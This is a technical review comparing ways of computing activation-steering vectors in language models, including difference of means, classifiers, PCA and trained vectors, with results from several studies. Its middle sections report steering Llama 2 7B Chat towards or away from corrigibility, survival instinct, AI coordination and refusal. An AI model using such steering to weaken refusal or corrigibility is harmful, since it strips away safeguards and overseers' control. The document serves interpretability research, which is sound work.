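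From the second step onwards, activations that the classifier already classifies well have less influence, and difficult ones have more. Correlations in the noise begin to affect training, and in the LDA example θ would move from (1, 0) towards (1, −0.9). Stopping early or penalising large weights keeps the direction closer to the difference of means. A similar adjustment to LDA changes the direction gradually. Adding 1 to both variances before inverting W gives (1, −0.45), whose cosine with the difference of means is 0.91, and adding 10 raises the cosine above 0.99. Two researchers can therefore get quite different classifier directions from the same activations if they train for different numbers of steps or use different penalties.

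The requirement for equal sets comes from the offset. If 60% of the activations are targets, the first step points along

0.6 mean(T) − 0.4 mean(B)

which still contains a fifth of the offset. With an offset of length 10 and a concept of length 1, the vector has an offset component of 2 and a concept component of only 0.6. Subtracting the overall mean before training prevents this. So does an intercept, a constant added to the score, if it starts at a value that matches the proportion of targets. But Beaglehole and colleagues left out the intercept when they extracted their directions, because they found that including one made steering worse.

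Classifier vectors can also steer worse because they are shorter. Im and Li scale the classifier vector to one standard deviation, measured over both sets together. In the two-coordinate example, this makes it 0.41 times as long as the difference of means. The difference in length grows as the angle between the two directions increases. In the corrigibility data, Im and Li found that the classifier vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter.

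### Early tests on truthfulness

Two studies from 2023 provided the first causal evidence on this question. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues used classifiers to select attention heads. However, the difference of means steered better than the classifiers' weights on a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. It also tolerated larger coefficients, so they used it for their main results.

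In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark asked Llama models to label factual statements as true or false, then added a direction to the activations for the statement and measured how much the probabilities of the two labels changed. The directions from logistic regression and the difference of means both classified statements well, but the difference-of-means direction was much better at making a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse.

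Marks and Tegmark explain why a classifier can miss the truth direction with an example like the LDA one. Suppose the directions for truth and another feature are not perpendicular. A classifier separates true from false statements most cleanly when it ignores the other feature, so its direction tilts away from the truth direction until it is perpendicular to the other feature. Marks and Tegmark use the inverse covariance to improve classification but the plain difference of means to intervene.

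The vectors in this comparison differed in length as well as direction. Each was scaled so that, as judged by its own classifier, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Under this rule, the classifier vector's length equals the length of the difference-of-means vector times the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.74, the classifier vector would be about a quarter shorter. Im and Li add that these early comparisons covered a single dataset or simple tasks such as judging true and false statements. The comparisons established that a good detector can steer poorly, but not how often this happens.

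### A worst-case argument for the difference of means

Belrose (2023), in *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing Is Worst-Case Optimal*, proposed a mathematical explanation for Marks and Tegmark's result. Suppose later layers read the concept from an activation through a linear score,

w · h + k

and the person who steers does not know w. The only assumption is that this score predicts the concept better than a constant guess does, as measured by a convex loss that rewards high scores for target activations and low scores for baseline ones.

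Such a score must be higher on average for the target activations, which means that w · δ > 0. Suppose the target average were no higher than the baseline average. Replacing every score with the average for its set cannot increase a convex loss. Moving both averages to a common value cannot increase it either, because this never lowers a target score or raises a baseline score. A constant guess would then be at least as good as the score, which contradicts the assumption that the score beats any constant guess.

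Adding αδ with a positive α therefore raises every score that meets the condition. Any vector that is not a positive multiple of δ would lower some useful score.

In the LDA example, suppose later layers detect fantasy using w = (1, 2), which is inefficient but still classifies 63% of activations correctly. A step of (1, 0) along the difference of means raises the score by 1. A step of (1, −0.9) along the LDA direction changes it by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the model would detect less fantasy.

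The guarantee is narrower than the title may suggest. It assumes that the model reads the concept linearly at the steered layer and that the training texts represent the concept correctly. If the target texts are also longer than the baseline texts, δ includes length, and the guarantee doesn't rule out this side effect. The guarantee also concerns the worst score the model could use, which may not be the one it actually uses. Suppose later layers have learned to read fantasy as efficiently as LDA, with w = (1, −0.9). A step of length 1 along the LDA direction then raises the score by 1.35, compared with 1 for the difference of means, so the classifier direction is better by this measure. The case for the difference of means is strongest when nothing is known about how the model uses the concept.

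### When classifiers and covariance correction help

The covariance correction that tilted the vector away from fantasy in the earlier example can also remove errors that a difference of means would keep. Suppose fantasy again raises the first coordinate by 2, but the noise is now uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 16 in the second. With only eight texts in each set, the two averages will typically differ by about 2 in the second coordinate by chance. The difference of means might then be δ = (2, 2), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true fantasy direction. LDA divides each coordinate by its variance and returns (2, 0.125), which has a cosine of 0.998.

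However, LDA needs a good estimate of the variances. Eight texts per set may be enough for a rough estimate with two coordinates, but not for estimating a full covariance matrix with thousands. The filter of Xenos and colleagues reduces this problem by using texts about other concepts. Unlike LDA, it only removes unwanted directions and does not add new ones to cancel noise.

Beaglehole and colleagues present the best practical case for directions from trained predictors. They use a Recursive Feature Machine, which can model a nonlinear relationship between activations and labels.

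1. Train a predictor of the concept on labelled activations from one layer.
2. At every training activation, calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest.
3. Combine the gradients into a matrix that shows which directions influence the predictions most.
4. Train the predictor again with more weight on these directions, and repeat the process.
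5. Take the top direction of the final matrix as the steering vector, and do the same for the other layers.

If the predictor were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and the result would be an ordinary classifier direction. The method is therefore a more flexible way to detect a concept in activations, yet its directions can also steer the model. Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B between human languages, programming languages and writing styles. In one example, they tried to make Llama interpret the surname Newton as the American football player Cam Newton. Llama described his career when steered with their vectors, but made errors when steered with PCA and linear regression, including a claim that Newton had invented the first baseball. The example shows only a few selected answers and does not include a difference of means.

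The method can also learn from graded labels. Beaglehole and colleagues trained it on appliance reviews rated from 1 to 5, then used the vectors to raise or lower the ratings in new reviews. A difference of means needs two groups, so it would have to treat reviews with different ratings as equivalent.

They find it surprising that detection directions work for steering at all. English and Chinese use different characters, so a classifier can distinguish them without any information about translation. They also illustrate how one direction could easily separate two sets while a quite different vector moves the first set onto the second. Their choice of texts may explain part of the success. The prompts for human languages end partway through a translation, and the method reads the activation at that point. A classifier can then learn which language the model is about to write, which is much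 closer to what steering needs to change than the language of a finished text.

Another option is to calculate how changing the activations affects the output. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, did this in ShellFlow, a small model that generates particle collisions instead of text. The model produces pairs of muons, and the mass calculated from each pair indicates whether the pair probably came from a Z boson. Vectors from a difference of means and from a linear classifier both changed the distribution of masses, but not in a way that made physical sense.

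Urquía-Calderón and colleagues then calculated the gradient of the mass with respect to the activations. They looked for a direction that strongly affected pairs near the Z boson's mass and weakly affected all others. Adding this vector moved the fitted mass from about 91 GeV (gigaelectronvolts) to values between 62 and 131 GeV, depending on the coefficient. The fitted masses stayed within 0.9 GeV of the values predicted from the gradients. At the coefficients tested, random vectors of the same length left the mass between 89 and 92 GeV. The steering was imperfect because it also broadened the peak in the distribution.

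The experiment doesn't compare the methods fairly, because Urquía-Calderón and colleagues used the difference of means and the classifier to try to change how many Z bosons appeared, but used the gradients to change the mass of those that did. It does show that covariance correction can be useful, though. Like LDA, their method compares how strongly a direction relates to the target with how strongly it relates to everything else. It makes this comparison with gradients instead of activations, and finds a direction for steering rather than for detecting the target. The method requires an output that can be measured and differentiated, such as a mass. To apply it to fantasy stories, a researcher would first need a numerical score for how fantastical the model's text is.

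## Why did the difference of means win when four recipes were tested side by side?

The difference of means probably won because it pointed in a more useful direction than the other three, and because the test allowed much stronger steering with it than with the PCA directions. Im and Li ran this comparison in 2025 on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the difference of means beat two PCA directions and a classifier direction for all seven behaviours. In free text, it led on only four, and the classifier direction led on the other three.

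### The design of the test

Im and Li built on the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues and used the same kind of paired multiple-choice questions. Four of the behaviours also appear in the earlier study: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, refusal and survival instinct. The others are self-awareness (of being an AI), wealth seeking and one-boxing (taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already forecast the choice).

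Two of these names are misleading. Under the instructions for rating free text, an answer scores high on survival instinct if it accepts being switched off, and high on wealth seeking if it shows no interest in wealth.

For each behaviour, Im and Li computed four vectors from the same texts:

- the difference of means
- the first principal component of the paired differences
- the first principal component of the target and baseline activations together
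- the weights of a linear classifier after 1,000 training steps

The researchers added every vector to the residual stream at layer 13. For each vector and behaviour, they tried the coefficients 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 on validation questions, kept the best one and scored it on separate test questions. They then repeated the procedure with negative coefficients, which should make the target answer less likely.

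This design isolates the recipe, because the data, the layer and the tuning are the same for all four vectors. However, it doesn't test the complete methods behind the recipes, which also use selected attention heads (for the classifier) and concept templates (for PCA). Im and Li also chose the layer and the site based on results for the difference of means, so another recipe might have done better at a different layer or site.

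### Multiple-choice results

The score is the average probability, in percent, that the model gives to the letter of the target answer. In each cell, the first number is the score after adding the vector and the second is the score after subtracting it. A good vector has a high first number and a low second one.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | Classifier | PCA of differences | PCA of all activations |
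|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 68.9 / 13.9 | 41.7 / 21.3 | 46.7 / 24.3 | 46.9 / 35.1 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 / 24.3 | 79.5 / 37.1 | 64.3 / 51.5 | 63.9 / 63.1 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 / 31.9 | 54.0 / 36.8 | 50.8 / 41.3 | 50.5 / 41.2 |
| Refusal | 87.5 / 23.3 | 79.2 / 48.7 | 64.5 / 63.0 | 64.9 / 63.7 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 / 14.4 | 40.3 / 17.6 | 36.2 / 32.6 | 35.9 / 32.9 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 / 22.1 | 43.1 / 34.5 | 54.5 / 33.7 | 54.8 / 33.6 |
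| Wealth seeking | 63.8 / 28.2 | 55.8 / 35.9 | 53.7 / 44.2 | 53.9 / 44.1 |
| Average | 71.1 / 22.6 | 56.2 / 33.1 | 53.0 / 41.5 | 53.0 / 44.8 |

The difference of means has the best score in every row, in both directions. On average, its two scores are 48 points apart, compared with 23 for the classifier and 11 for the PCA of differences. When Im and Li steered refusal, adding the PCA vector had almost the same effect as subtracting it, so it gave them practically no control over the behaviour.

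The overall ranking is more reliable than the gap for any one behaviour because it is the same for all seven behaviours. Im and Li also report how often the model preferred the target answer. These percentages are all even numbers, which fits a test of 50 questions per behaviour, the number Panickssery and colleagues used. With 50 questions, an accuracy of about 60% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The difference of means led the next-best recipe by 44 points for self-awareness (80% compared with 36%) but by only 6 points, or three questions, for survival instinct and wealth seeking.

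Im and Li do not report how the model answered without steering, so readers can't tell from their tables whether a weak vector helped at all. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* finds that evaluations of steering lack four things, including baseline comparisons. Panickssery and colleagues do report the same model's scores without steering and after adding the difference of means at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1.

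| Behaviour | Unsteered (Panickssery and colleagues) | Difference of means, coefficient 1 (Panickssery and colleagues) | Difference of means, tuned (Im and Li) | Classifier, tuned (Im and Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 30 | 75 | 68.9 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility | 64 | 91 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Refusal | 74 | 89 | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| Survival instinct | 34 | 62 | 61.7 | 43.1 |

The two studies agree closely on the difference of means, although Panickssery and colleagues also rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours. If the unsteered scores carry over, the classifier raised all four behaviours by 5 to 15 points, and the difference of means raised them by 14 to 39. Both PCA vectors left corrigibility close to its starting score of 64%.

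### Free-text results

To test free text, Im and Li removed the answer options and let the model respond to the question alone. They also computed new vectors from activations at the end of written-out answers instead of answer letters. GPT-4 then rated how strongly each response showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 10. Im and Li did not tune the coefficient this time. Their main measure is the gap between the rating at a coefficient of 1 and the rating at −1.

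| Behaviour | Difference of means, added / subtracted | Gap | Classifier, added / subtracted | Gap | PCA of differences, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.36 / 0.46 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Corrigibility | 7.04 / 4.76 | 2.28 | 7.82 / 0.24 | 7.58 | −0.16 |
| One-boxing | 8.24 / 5.58 | 2.66 | 7.39 / 7.30 | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Refusal | 10 / 9.6 | 0.40 | 10 / 10 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
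| Self-awareness | 9.16 / 8.40 | 0.76 | 9.00 / 9.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 5.30 / 4.41 | 0.89 | 5.98 / 4.52 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| Wealth seeking | 8.90 / 8.46 | 0.44 | 9.38 / 6.86 | 2.52 | 0.12 |

In free text, the difference of means has the largest gap for four of the seven behaviours and the classifier for the other three. These results only partly support Im and Li's conclusion that their multiple-choice findings carry over to free text. The classifier has the higher average gap, at 1.65 compared with 1.09 for the difference of means, but only because of corrigibility. Without that behaviour, the classifier averages 0.66 and the difference of means 0.90. Neither recipe is clearly better in free text, though both do far better than the PCA of differences.

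Three of the four wins for the difference of means are also small, and only its lead on one-boxing is large. For coordination, it wins by 0.22, but every rating is at or below 0.5 out of 10, so both sets of responses show almost none of the behaviour. For self-awareness, nearly all the ratings are close to 9.

The refusal scores show a problem that the gaps don't. The PCA vectors had little effect, leaving the refusal score at about 4.5, close to the unsteered 4.6 that Panickssery and colleagues report for their free-text test. Adding the difference of means raised the score to 10, as it should, but subtracting it also raised the score, to 9.6, when it should have made the model refuse less. The classifier vector scored 10 in both directions. Steering may have garbled the responses, and GPT-4 might count a garbled response as a failure to answer, but Im and Li print no steered responses that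 would settle this. *SteeringSafety* (2025) lists reduced fluency and overgeneralisation among the known side effects of steering, and Im and Li measured neither.

### What the optimality theorem proves

Im and Li support their results with a theorem stating that the difference of means is the optimal steering vector. Let d again be the difference between the two activations in a pair, and d̄ the average of these differences. The theorem concerns the vector v that minimises the average squared error, E|d − v|², and its proof takes two lines:

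E|d − v|² = E|d − d̄|² + |d̄ − v|²

The first term on the right does not depend on v, and the second is zero only if v = d̄.

The first line holds because d − d̄ averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. Im and Li reach the same result by setting the derivative of the error to zero.

This is a general fact about averages, so it holds for any paired measurements, even activations on unrelated texts paired at random. It doesn't involve the model's output, so "optimal" means closest to the target activations, not best at producing the target behaviour. The squared error also weights errors of the same size equally in every direction, even if later layers ignore one direction and depend heavily on another. Belrose's worst-case argument for the same vector is more relevant to steering because it accounts for how later layers might read the concept.

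A vector can be optimal in this sense and still move many examples the wrong way. Suppose half the pairs differ by (3, 0) and the other half by (−1, 0). The mean difference is (1, 0), and adding it lowers the average squared error from 5 to 4. But in the second half, it moves every baseline activation away from its partner, doubling the distance between them. Im and Li acknowledge that minimising the average error guarantees nothing for individual examples.

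The experiment also differs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem fixes the vector's length as well as its direction, so the best coefficient should always be 1, yet Im and Li tuned the coefficient and do not report which values worked best. The activations in the theorem come from texts that already contain an answer letter. When the model answers a test question, it hasn't written a letter yet, so the activation the vector is added to belongs to neither group.

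Adding the difference of means moves the baseline average to the target average along every direction, including the classifier's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows in plots that, for the same Llama model, this addition lines up the baseline activations with the target activations along the direction a logistic regression classifier learned.

### How vector length limited the PCA directions

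Im and Li tested the recipes with the same six coefficients, but the vectors were scaled differently. The difference of means kept its natural length, the PCA vectors had length 1, and the classifier vectors had a length of one standard deviation. A coefficient of 3 therefore adds three times the full mean difference in the first case, but a vector of length 3 with PCA.

The severity of this limit depends on the length of the mean difference, which Im and Li do not report. Their plots of the corrigibility data allow a rough estimate. Each plot shows the activations' projections onto one of the four vectors. The horizontal axis runs from about −60 to 60 for the difference of means but only from about −5 to 10 for the PCA of all activations. By definition, no direction of length 1 can show more variance than the first principal component of the same activations, so the wider range must come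 from the length of the mean difference. This suggests a length of about six or more.

If that is right, the strongest push with a PCA vector had a length of 3, about the same as the weakest push with the difference of means. The test then compared weak pushes along the PCA vectors with pushes along the difference of means that ranged from weak to very strong. The PCA vectors might have scored higher with coefficients of 10 or 20. This seems unlikely for corrigibility, because the target and baseline activations differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector, and a longer vector would still point the wrong way. Im and Li show no such plots for the other six behaviours, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from direction and how much from length. They also don't mention giving the paired differences random signs, which might have improved the direction of the PCA vectors.

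The limit matters less for the classifier. If the target and baseline sets are equally large, the variance along any direction is

σ² = σ_w² + (g/2)²

where σ_w² is the variance within the sets and g is the gap between their averages. The standard deviation σ is therefore at least half of g. With a coefficient of 2, the classifier vector always carries the average baseline activation at least as far as the target average, measured along its own direction, and Im and Li allowed coefficients up to 3.

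Im and Li nevertheless attribute the classifier's weaker result for corrigibility to its vector being short, citing a narrower horizontal range in its plot. In the first version of their paper, however, the horizontal axes of both plots are labelled from −60 to 60, so any difference must be in how the points spread within them. Tuning should also have made up for a moderately shorter vector. The classifier fell furthest behind on coordination and self-awareness, by about 25 points each, more likely because its direction was still poor after 1,000 training steps.

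In free text, the same scaling rule may have favoured the classifier. The last words of written-out answers vary in many ways unrelated to the behaviour, which makes σ larger. If the averages are 2 units apart and the standard deviation within each set is 3, the classifier vector has a length of about 3.2, which is longer than the gap between the averages. Because Im and Li used only coefficients of 1 and −1 in this test, the classifier's large lead on corrigibility could reflect a longer vector, a better direction or both.

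Comparing the methods at the same measured strength would separate these explanations. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* uses validation data to calibrate five ways of applying a steering vector to the same average concept score, then compares the quality of the generated text. Im and Li could have done the same by increasing each coefficient until the target probability reached, say, 70%, and then measuring fluency and side effects.

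### Harm to answers that were already right

Most evaluations apply a steering vector to every test question, including those where the unsteered model already prefers the target answer. Im and Li looked at these questions separately. The table shows how much steering changed the probability of the target answer on them, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | Classifier | PCA of differences |
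|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | −9.1 | +8.8 | −12.6 |
| Corrigibility | −44.4 | +10.7 | −1.3 |
| One-boxing | −6.6 | +12.4 | +1.6 |
| Refusal | −33.5 | +2.6 | −7.6 |
| Self-awareness | −20.8 | +1.4 | −19.4 |
| Survival instinct | −53.3 | +7.4 | +6.3 |
| Wealth seeking | −24.0 | +9.8 | −5.2 |

The difference of means won on all questions but performed worst here. It made the desired answer less likely for every behaviour, by 27 points on average, while the classifier made it more likely for every behaviour. The PCA vector also lowered the result on self-awareness by 19 points, so it was long enough to change the model's answers to those questions.

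Im and Li attribute the damage to how the vector is computed. It maps baseline activations onto target activations, without accounting for its effect on activations that are already on the target side. Adding the vector moves those activations past the region that the target texts occupy, and the model's response is unpredictable beyond it. They infer that the difference of means must greatly improve results on the other questions to win overall, and they recommend applying steering vectors more selectively.

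Overshooting is a plausible explanation, but the figures suggest that steering also reversed the order of the questions. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the corrigibility questions that started on the target side and lost 44.4 points must have ended at an average of 55.6% or less. The average over all corrigibility questions was 85.7%. If both results come from the same coefficient, the questions that started on the other side must have ended at an average above 85.7%, well above those that started on the target side. The same calculation shows a reversal for refusal and survival instinct. A vector that only promoted the behaviour would not reorder the questions like this.

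The two tables may simply use different coefficients. Im and Li do not state which coefficient they used to measure the harm. For refusal, a fall of 33.5 points fits the overall score of 87.5% only if the unsteered model preferred the target answer on at most 37% of the questions. But Panickssery and colleagues found an unsteered average of 74%, which is possible only if the model preferred the target answer on at least 48%. Either the test questions differed, or Im and Li measured the harm and the overall scores at different coefficients.

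Evidence from Panickssery and colleagues also suggests that the harm depends on the steering strength. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to show each behaviour and then added the difference of means with a coefficient of 1. The fine-tuned models already gave the target answer a high probability, which left plenty of room for it to fall, but the average changed only from 93% to 95% for corrigibility, from 100% to 99% for refusal and from 82% to 79% for survival instinct. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this is not a direct replication, but it shows that a high starting probability alone does not lead to a collapse.

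The classifier's advantage on these questions may also come from weaker steering rather than a better direction, but the table omits the coefficients needed to tell which. Anyone steering a model that already behaves as desired most of the time should measure those cases separately, because a good overall average can hide large losses among them.

### No test of a general baseline

Im and Li built all four of their vectors from two labelled sets of answers. They did not test a raw average or a mean-centred vector with a general baseline. Subtracting the mean of both sets together would only have halved the difference of means. Subtracting the mean of ordinary web text would have given a different vector, one that also contained whatever distinguishes multiple-choice questions in a chat format from web text. Their results help someone who already has matched pairs choose a recipe, but they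 don't show how much worse steering would be with only the target texts and a general dataset.

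## How do these vectors rank when steering free text towards arbitrary concepts?

For steering free text towards arbitrary concepts, the difference of means ranks above PCA and classifier directions but far below finetuning or a written instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found this order in *AXBENCH*, which tested 500 concepts at each of four sites in Gemma 2. A concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge has no natural opposite, so they couldn't use matched pairs of answers like those for Im and Li's seven behaviours. They instead subtracted the average activation for the model's ordinary responses, which makes their "DiffMean" close to a mean-centred vector.

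### How AxBench tests a vector

AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and usually have a language model briefly describe the texts on which each one is active. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. One description is "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

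They built 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without.

1. GPT-4o mini assigns the concept to a genre: text, code or mathematics.
2. For instructions from that genre, GPT-4o mini writes responses that include the concept. These are the target texts.
3. For instructions from all three genres, the Gemma model that will later be steered writes its usual responses. These are the baseline texts, and every concept shares them.

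To test a vector, Wu and colleagues add it while the model responds to ten general requests. GPT-4o mini then rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and three ratings of 1 give 1, the lowest score above zero.

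In AxBench, all the recipes in this report produce vectors of length 1. The coefficient is a tuned factor multiplied by the largest dot product between the vector and any activation in a set of test passages. Wu and colleagues try 14 factors for each concept, choose the one that scores best on five of the requests, and report its score on the other five.

AxBench is a fairer test of direction than Im and Li's comparison, in which the difference of means kept its natural length and could shift activations much further than the PCA vectors. Two vectors that point the same way get the same AxBench score, whatever their original lengths. A low score therefore means the direction worked poorly at every strength tried, or the best strength lay outside the range. The score for one concept is rough because it uses only five responses, but the average for a site covers 2,500 responses.

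### Steering and detection scores

Wu and colleagues also tested detection, which means recognising passages that contain the concept. They scored each passage using the dot products between the vector and the passage's activations. The detection score is the probability that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four sites.

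| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT finetuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
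| PCA of target activations | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Classifier direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained at a fixed strength | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Full finetuning updates all the model's weights, LoRA trains small additions to them, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction for Gemma to include the concept even where it seems out of place. The score for full finetuning covers only 20 concepts per layer.

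The difference of means beat the autoencoder feature, both PCA methods and the classifier at all four sites, but its average score was only 0.239. Every successful response scores between 1 and 2, so 12% to 24% of the responses scored above zero. The rest left out the concept, ignored the instruction or were unreadable. The same calculation gives 45% to 89% for prompting.

Stronger versions exist of both PCA methods that Wu and colleagues tested. They ran one on the target activations alone, ignoring the difference from the baseline, and ran the other, linear artificial tomography, without the template that names the concept. They did not test PCA on labelled differences with random signs, so the scores don't show how it would rank.

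### Why good detectors can steer badly

The classifier and the difference of means did not differ significantly in how well they detected concepts, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. The gap between detecting and steering that early studies found for truthfulness is therefore also common in free text.

Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the sparse autoencoder by choosing, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in the training texts. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing a steering vector by its detection score can therefore fail to improve steering, even when detection improves a lot.

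A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914 on the detection task. Vocabulary was enough to identify most examples, even though the test included some harder passages in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense. High detection scores are therefore weaker evidence that a vector captures the concept in the form the model uses when it writes.

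### What else DiffMean contains

The baseline texts do not depend on the concept, so they serve the same purpose as the web texts that Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted. They are closer to the steered model's output than web texts are, because the same model generated them in the same chat format. Subtracting them should remove the offset and much of what is typical of Gemma's responses to instructions.

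But the target and baseline texts differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the target texts and Gemma wrote the baseline, so DiffMean probably includes a difference in writing style. The genres also differ. Wu and colleagues drew 70% of the baseline instructions from text, 15% from code and 15% from mathematics, while the target instructions all came from the concept's own genre. If each genre and author adds its own component to the average activation, the vector for a text concept is

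concept + author difference + 0.3 text − 0.15 code − 0.15 mathematics

and the vector for a code concept is

concept + author difference + 0.85 code − 0.7 text − 0.15 mathematics

This is an inference from how the data was built, not a measured result. If it is right, steering with each vector partly changes the style or genre, and DiffMean's low score is partly due to its data rather than the method. The ranking of the methods is less affected, since the classifier was trained on the same texts.

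The author difference could also explain why Xenos and colleagues got better results on AxBench by subtracting the grand mean over all concepts. Suppose GPT-4o mini wrote the texts for 20 concepts and the steered model wrote one neutral set. The grand mean of these 21 sets then contains 20/21 of the author difference, so subtracting it leaves only 1/21 in each concept vector, while subtracting a neutral baseline leaves all of it.

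### Better-selected sparse autoencoder features

Most of the sparse autoencoder features in AxBench had no measurable success at steering. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the vector trained at a fixed strength averaged 0.001, so it scored zero on almost every concept. It still had a 32% win rate against the autoencoder features in a concept-by-concept comparison that counts a tie as half a win. Nearly all of that win rate must come from ties at zero, which means about 64% of the features also scored zero.

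Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions may be partly to blame, because a feature can't pass the test if its description doesn't match its effect on the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up by replacing the automatic descriptions with topics that people had assigned to texts.

1. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".
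2. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag when this share passed a threshold.
3. They compared the predictions with the real tags and dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as features that scored low on a measure of their effect on the output.
4. They kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.
5. They steered by fixing the feature's activity at one of 20 levels, choosing the level separately for each match.

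For several forums, the average steering score came close to the original benchmark's LoRA score of about 0.6 for this model, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train these models to follow instructions, though that doesn't make prompting less useful in practice.

The best evidence for their explanation is a control in the same study. When they steered with 100 random features and the original descriptions, the score was about as low as Wu and colleagues had found. The improvement therefore did not come just from a different judge or steering method. Removing the filter for effects on the output also changed little, so most of the improvement came from matching features to human tags.

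However, the comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen copied the LoRA score from a test on other concepts and at other layers. Their tags name simpler topics, and prompting also improved with these tags. They also kept only the topics that a feature matched best, while a user usually starts with a topic and may not find a feature that represents it. They did not compute a difference of means for the same tags, so the results do not show that the selected features beat it.

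The rebuttal also describes the original test incorrectly, in a way that favours its own argument. It says that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, and presents choosing a strength for each feature as an improvement. But the original paper states that they chose the strength for each concept and method, so this choice cannot explain the difference in results.

Jørgensen and Hansen also doubt the judge more generally, because it gave concept scores of zero to some responses that were on the right topic or a closely related one. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than GPT-4o mini did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another. Overly harsh scoring would lower all the scores without necessarily changing their order.

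### Vectors trained on the model's output

A difference of means describes how two sets of activations differ, but it is calculated without considering how adding it affects the model. Training a vector can account for this effect. In the simplest version, researchers add a vector while the model processes the target responses and adjust it to make each next word in them more probable, keeping the model's weights fixed.

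ReFT-r1, the trained vector that Wu and colleagues propose, combines this objective with detection. During training, the strength of the addition is the average of the few largest dot products between the vector and the activations in a passage, and a penalty pushes the remaining dot products towards zero. Training thus favours a direction that is active on a few relevant tokens and also makes the target response more likely. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating, so its advantage over the difference of means did not come merely from stronger steering.

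Training alone is not enough, since the vector trained at a fixed strength scored only 0.026. Later studies changed the training method. One approach trains the vector at many strengths, so that it still works when the coefficient is adjusted later. Another, RePS from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), changes the objective by training on preferences between responses with and without the concept, in both directions. Across four sizes of Gemma, RePS did consistently better than the next-word objective and BiPO, an earlier preference method, and it narrowed the gap to prompting.

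Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the coefficient together with the vector, so they don't need to search for a coefficient for each concept. They also add the vector to only four tokens, at the beginning and end of the prompt, and not to the generated tokens. The table compares their best version with earlier results on AxBench.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
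|---|---|---|
| Vector trained at a fixed strength | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | not reported | 0.546 |
| Vector trained at varied strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Vector trained on preferences (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Prompt-only vector trained on preferences | 0.803 | 0.905 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |

Bao and colleagues copied the scores in the first two rows and the last from Wu and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods. They also copied the scores for RePS and for the vector trained at varied strengths. For their own vector, they used the same 500 concepts per site and GPT-4o mini as the judge, so the comparison with the difference of means is fairly close. The autoencoder score is harder to compare. It comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who select features by their effect on the output.

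On these figures, the best trained vector scores almost three times as high as the difference of means in both models. It also beats prompting in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Bao and colleagues tested 100 concepts in Qwen2.5-32B and ran the prompting baseline themselves. Their vector scored 1.102, slightly above prompting at 1.060. They did not test a difference of means in that model.

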